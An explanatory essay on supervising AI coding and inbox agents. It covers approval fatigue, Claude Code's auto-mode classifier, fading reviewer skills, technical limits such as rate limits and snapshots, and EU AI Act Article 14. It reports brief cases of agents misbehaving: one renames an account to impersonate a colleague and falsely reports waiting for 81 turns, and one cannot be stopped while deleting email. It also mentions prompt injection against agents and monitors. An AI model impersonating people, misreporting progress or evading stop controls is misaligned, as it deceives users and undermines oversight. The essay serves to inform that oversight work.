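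Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away. Some users switched the checks off. Others kept clicking "approve" but gradually stopped paying attention to the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

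Users approved 93% of AI agents' requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic later found that users approved 97% of individual commands but rejected multi-step plans more often. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Stronger evidence is that people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic disguised among the requests in a test.

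Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who spends 5 seconds on each request spends 17 minutes a day on approvals and sees a dangerous request every five days. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests, they stop one about every five weeks. They might catch more by spending 30 seconds on each request, but that would take 100 minutes a day, nearly all of it on harmless commands. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings with one click faced a similar problem.

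### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, where a turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.

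These users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of their attention, since they can ignore routine steps and concentrate on the ones that look wrong. Anthropic notes that part of the change may also come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. Interruptions reflect only the problems that users noticed or suspected, so the study cannot show how many they missed.

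The time between checks has grown too. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user can follow most 45-second turns as they happen, but after a 45-minute turn they usually have to rely on the record of what the agent did.

### Replacing the user with a checker

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate AI model called a classifier now does most of the approving. It checks each action before it runs and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own working environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default on 14 August 2026 for individual subscribers and small teams, while large organisations still had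 to opt in. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

In the test with disguised commands, auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic also reported serious unintended harm in 2.4% of sessions with auto mode and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. The difference in the test is so large that the checker is very probably better than a tired person at catching such commands. The figures from real sessions are harder to interpret, because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt their users less.

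A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets through 11 in every 100, and it also blocks some safe actions. Attackers can also hide instructions to the agent in a file or web page, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic keeps such content away from the classifier so that the same text cannot mislead both the agent and the classifier. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the company still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment when it introduced auto mode.

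Automatic approval also leaves users with less idea of what the agent has been doing when they need to intervene. Someone who clicked through 200 requests at least saw 200 commands go past, while someone using auto mode may see only the few that the checker blocked.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Approval fatigue probably passes after a rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents also does longer-lasting damage, because people lose the skills that supervision requires.

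The argument extends Bainbridge's account of plant operators' fading skills to people who use agents. These users get less practice at the task, at looking for evidence and at considering alternatives, and they become more inclined to accept whatever the agent produces. Beginners may be worst off, since they may never learn the task well enough to judge the agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a sign of good work. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, which would make careful checking even rarer. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the action was right.

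The evidence is suggestive:

- Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Developers who relied on agents became distant from the code they had to review, and struggled to find and fix even simple problems.
- People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions.
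- Users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily.

Mitchell and colleagues take these findings from other research and report no new experiment. The developers may have taken the same shortcuts on their first day with an agent, so the shortcuts do not show that a skill has declined. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch a dangerous command. A direct test would measure how well people find errors, have some of them supervise agents for several months while others do the work themselves, and then measure again. A decline is plausible, given what happened to operators of older automation, but nobody knows how large it is because no one has run such a test.

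Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The reply is fair, but the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that users are adapting somewhat.

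Better explanations and records would only partly solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that people seldom read them closely. A better display also can't make reviewers less tired or teach them a task they have never done.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences depends on the same human judgment that is weakening. Their answer seems right for present agents, but it would be weaker if developers could verify an agent's reliability without relying on users' ratings.

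### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors and 40 real ones, the output probably contained about 50 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 10. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

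These measures take time away from the work that agents are supposed to speed up. Measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge their performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on finding planted errors. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer, so a company that builds such a system may lose customers to one that does not.

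### Technical limits on what an agent can do

People can also set limits that hold when nobody is paying attention. All of those below could have reduced the damage to an inbox:

| Limit | Example for an inbox | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The agent can read email but cannot delete it | The user has to do the deleting | Harm within the permissions, such as leaking what it reads |
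| Rate or spending limit | At most five deletions a minute | Large jobs take much longer | A single serious action |
| Trial run | The agent lists the emails it would delete | Someone has to read the list | Problems that appear only in the real run |
| Snapshot | A copy of the inbox from before the task | Storage, and the loss of later changes when restoring | Effects outside the copy, such as sent email |
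| Delayed commitment | Deleted email stays in the trash for 30 days | Steps that depend on the result have to wait | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |
| Automated checker | A second model reviews each deletion | Computing time and false alarms | Harmful actions that look safe |

Restricted permissions are the most dependable of these, because the email service enforces them and compaction cannot remove them. But they take effort to set up. Anthropic describes its sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. Security specialists recommend running OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, behind strict firewall rules. This protects the files on the real computer, but not an inbox if the user has given the agent the password.

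A rate limit reduces the harm an agent can do before somebody responds. If Yue had needed four minutes to stop an agent limited to five deletions a minute, she would have lost 20 emails instead of hundreds. But at that rate, clearing 3,000 emails would take ten hours. A limit on the total, such as a pause after every 50 deletions, would interrupt a long job less often than requiring approval for each deletion. For payments, the limit should apply to the amount of money as well as the number of transfers, since one large transfer can do more harm than 50 small ones.

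Yue had in effect asked for a trial run, but the agent could still act, and her instruction was the only safeguard. The test inbox was also a kind of trial, but it was too small to trigger compaction. A trial is more useful when it runs at full size and the agent has no power to act. Even then, the agent may act differently on the next run, because the model generates its actions afresh each time. It is safer to have an ordinary program carry out exactly the list that the user approved.

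### What a snapshot can restore

Snapshots, seemingly the closest thing to an undo command, can fix fewer failures than one might expect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. An AI model classified the runs, so the counts are approximate.

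In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would let it try again, but the account would keep its new name.

Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also cause new harm, because it may erase the agent's record of a payment and lead the agent to make it twice. Conventional payment software avoids this by giving each request an identifying key, so the bank can reject a repeat. But a restored agent may write a slightly different request with a different key, and the bank will treat it as new. The record of completed payments therefore has to be stored where restoring the snapshot won't change it.

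The study gives some support for using independent checkers. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these no agent acted on it. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. A checker that read this evidence could have raised the alarm while much of the work was still to come, although it would also have raised some false alarms in runs that were going well.

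### Many agents at once

One person can now start far more work than they can follow. Willison notes that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, is a heavy user of parallel agents. OpenClaw's January documentation lists default limits of four main runs and eight subordinate agent runs at a time.

If 12 agents each take an action every 10 seconds, they take 72 a minute, and a person who needs 5 seconds to check each action can check only 12. Reviewing a sample helps find frequent mistakes but will miss most rare ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, these agents will take a harmful action about every two hours and twenty minutes, and a person who checks a sixth of the actions will probably miss each one.

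Spending limits on individual agents add up, so the user also needs a limit on the total. Twelve agents with a limit of $100 each can spend $1,200. A user who suspects a fault that affects all the agents, such as a bad instruction in a shared file, needs one control that stops them all. OpenClaw's /stop command ends the current run and any subordinate agents it has started, but agents in other conversations keep working.

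Teams of agents can fail in ways that are hard for users to see. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A user who read only the answer would have assumed that the team had finished. A user with a dozen such answers to read would be unlikely to open the record behind each one.

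### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these concerns by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

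These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but amendments approved that June postponed them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14, because an agent is not high-risk merely because it acts by itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but not a typical coding agent. An assistant that tidies a personal inbox would probably be exempt too, however quickly it can delete emails.

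Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The stop requirement shows part of the difficulty. OpenClaw had a working stop command in February 2026, but Yue could not stop it from a phone. Article 14 does not set a maximum time for a stop to take effect or require it to work without the agent's cooperation.

The Article also allows a better reading, because it requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and lets providers build them into the system. For a fast agent, these measures could reasonably include permissions, rate limits and delays as well as a person at a screen. Much will depend on the technical standards that translate the Act into specific requirements. The standard on human oversight was still a draft in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance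 specifically on agents. A useful standard would require providers to measure how long a trained overseer takes to notice a failure and stop it, and how much the agent can do in that time.
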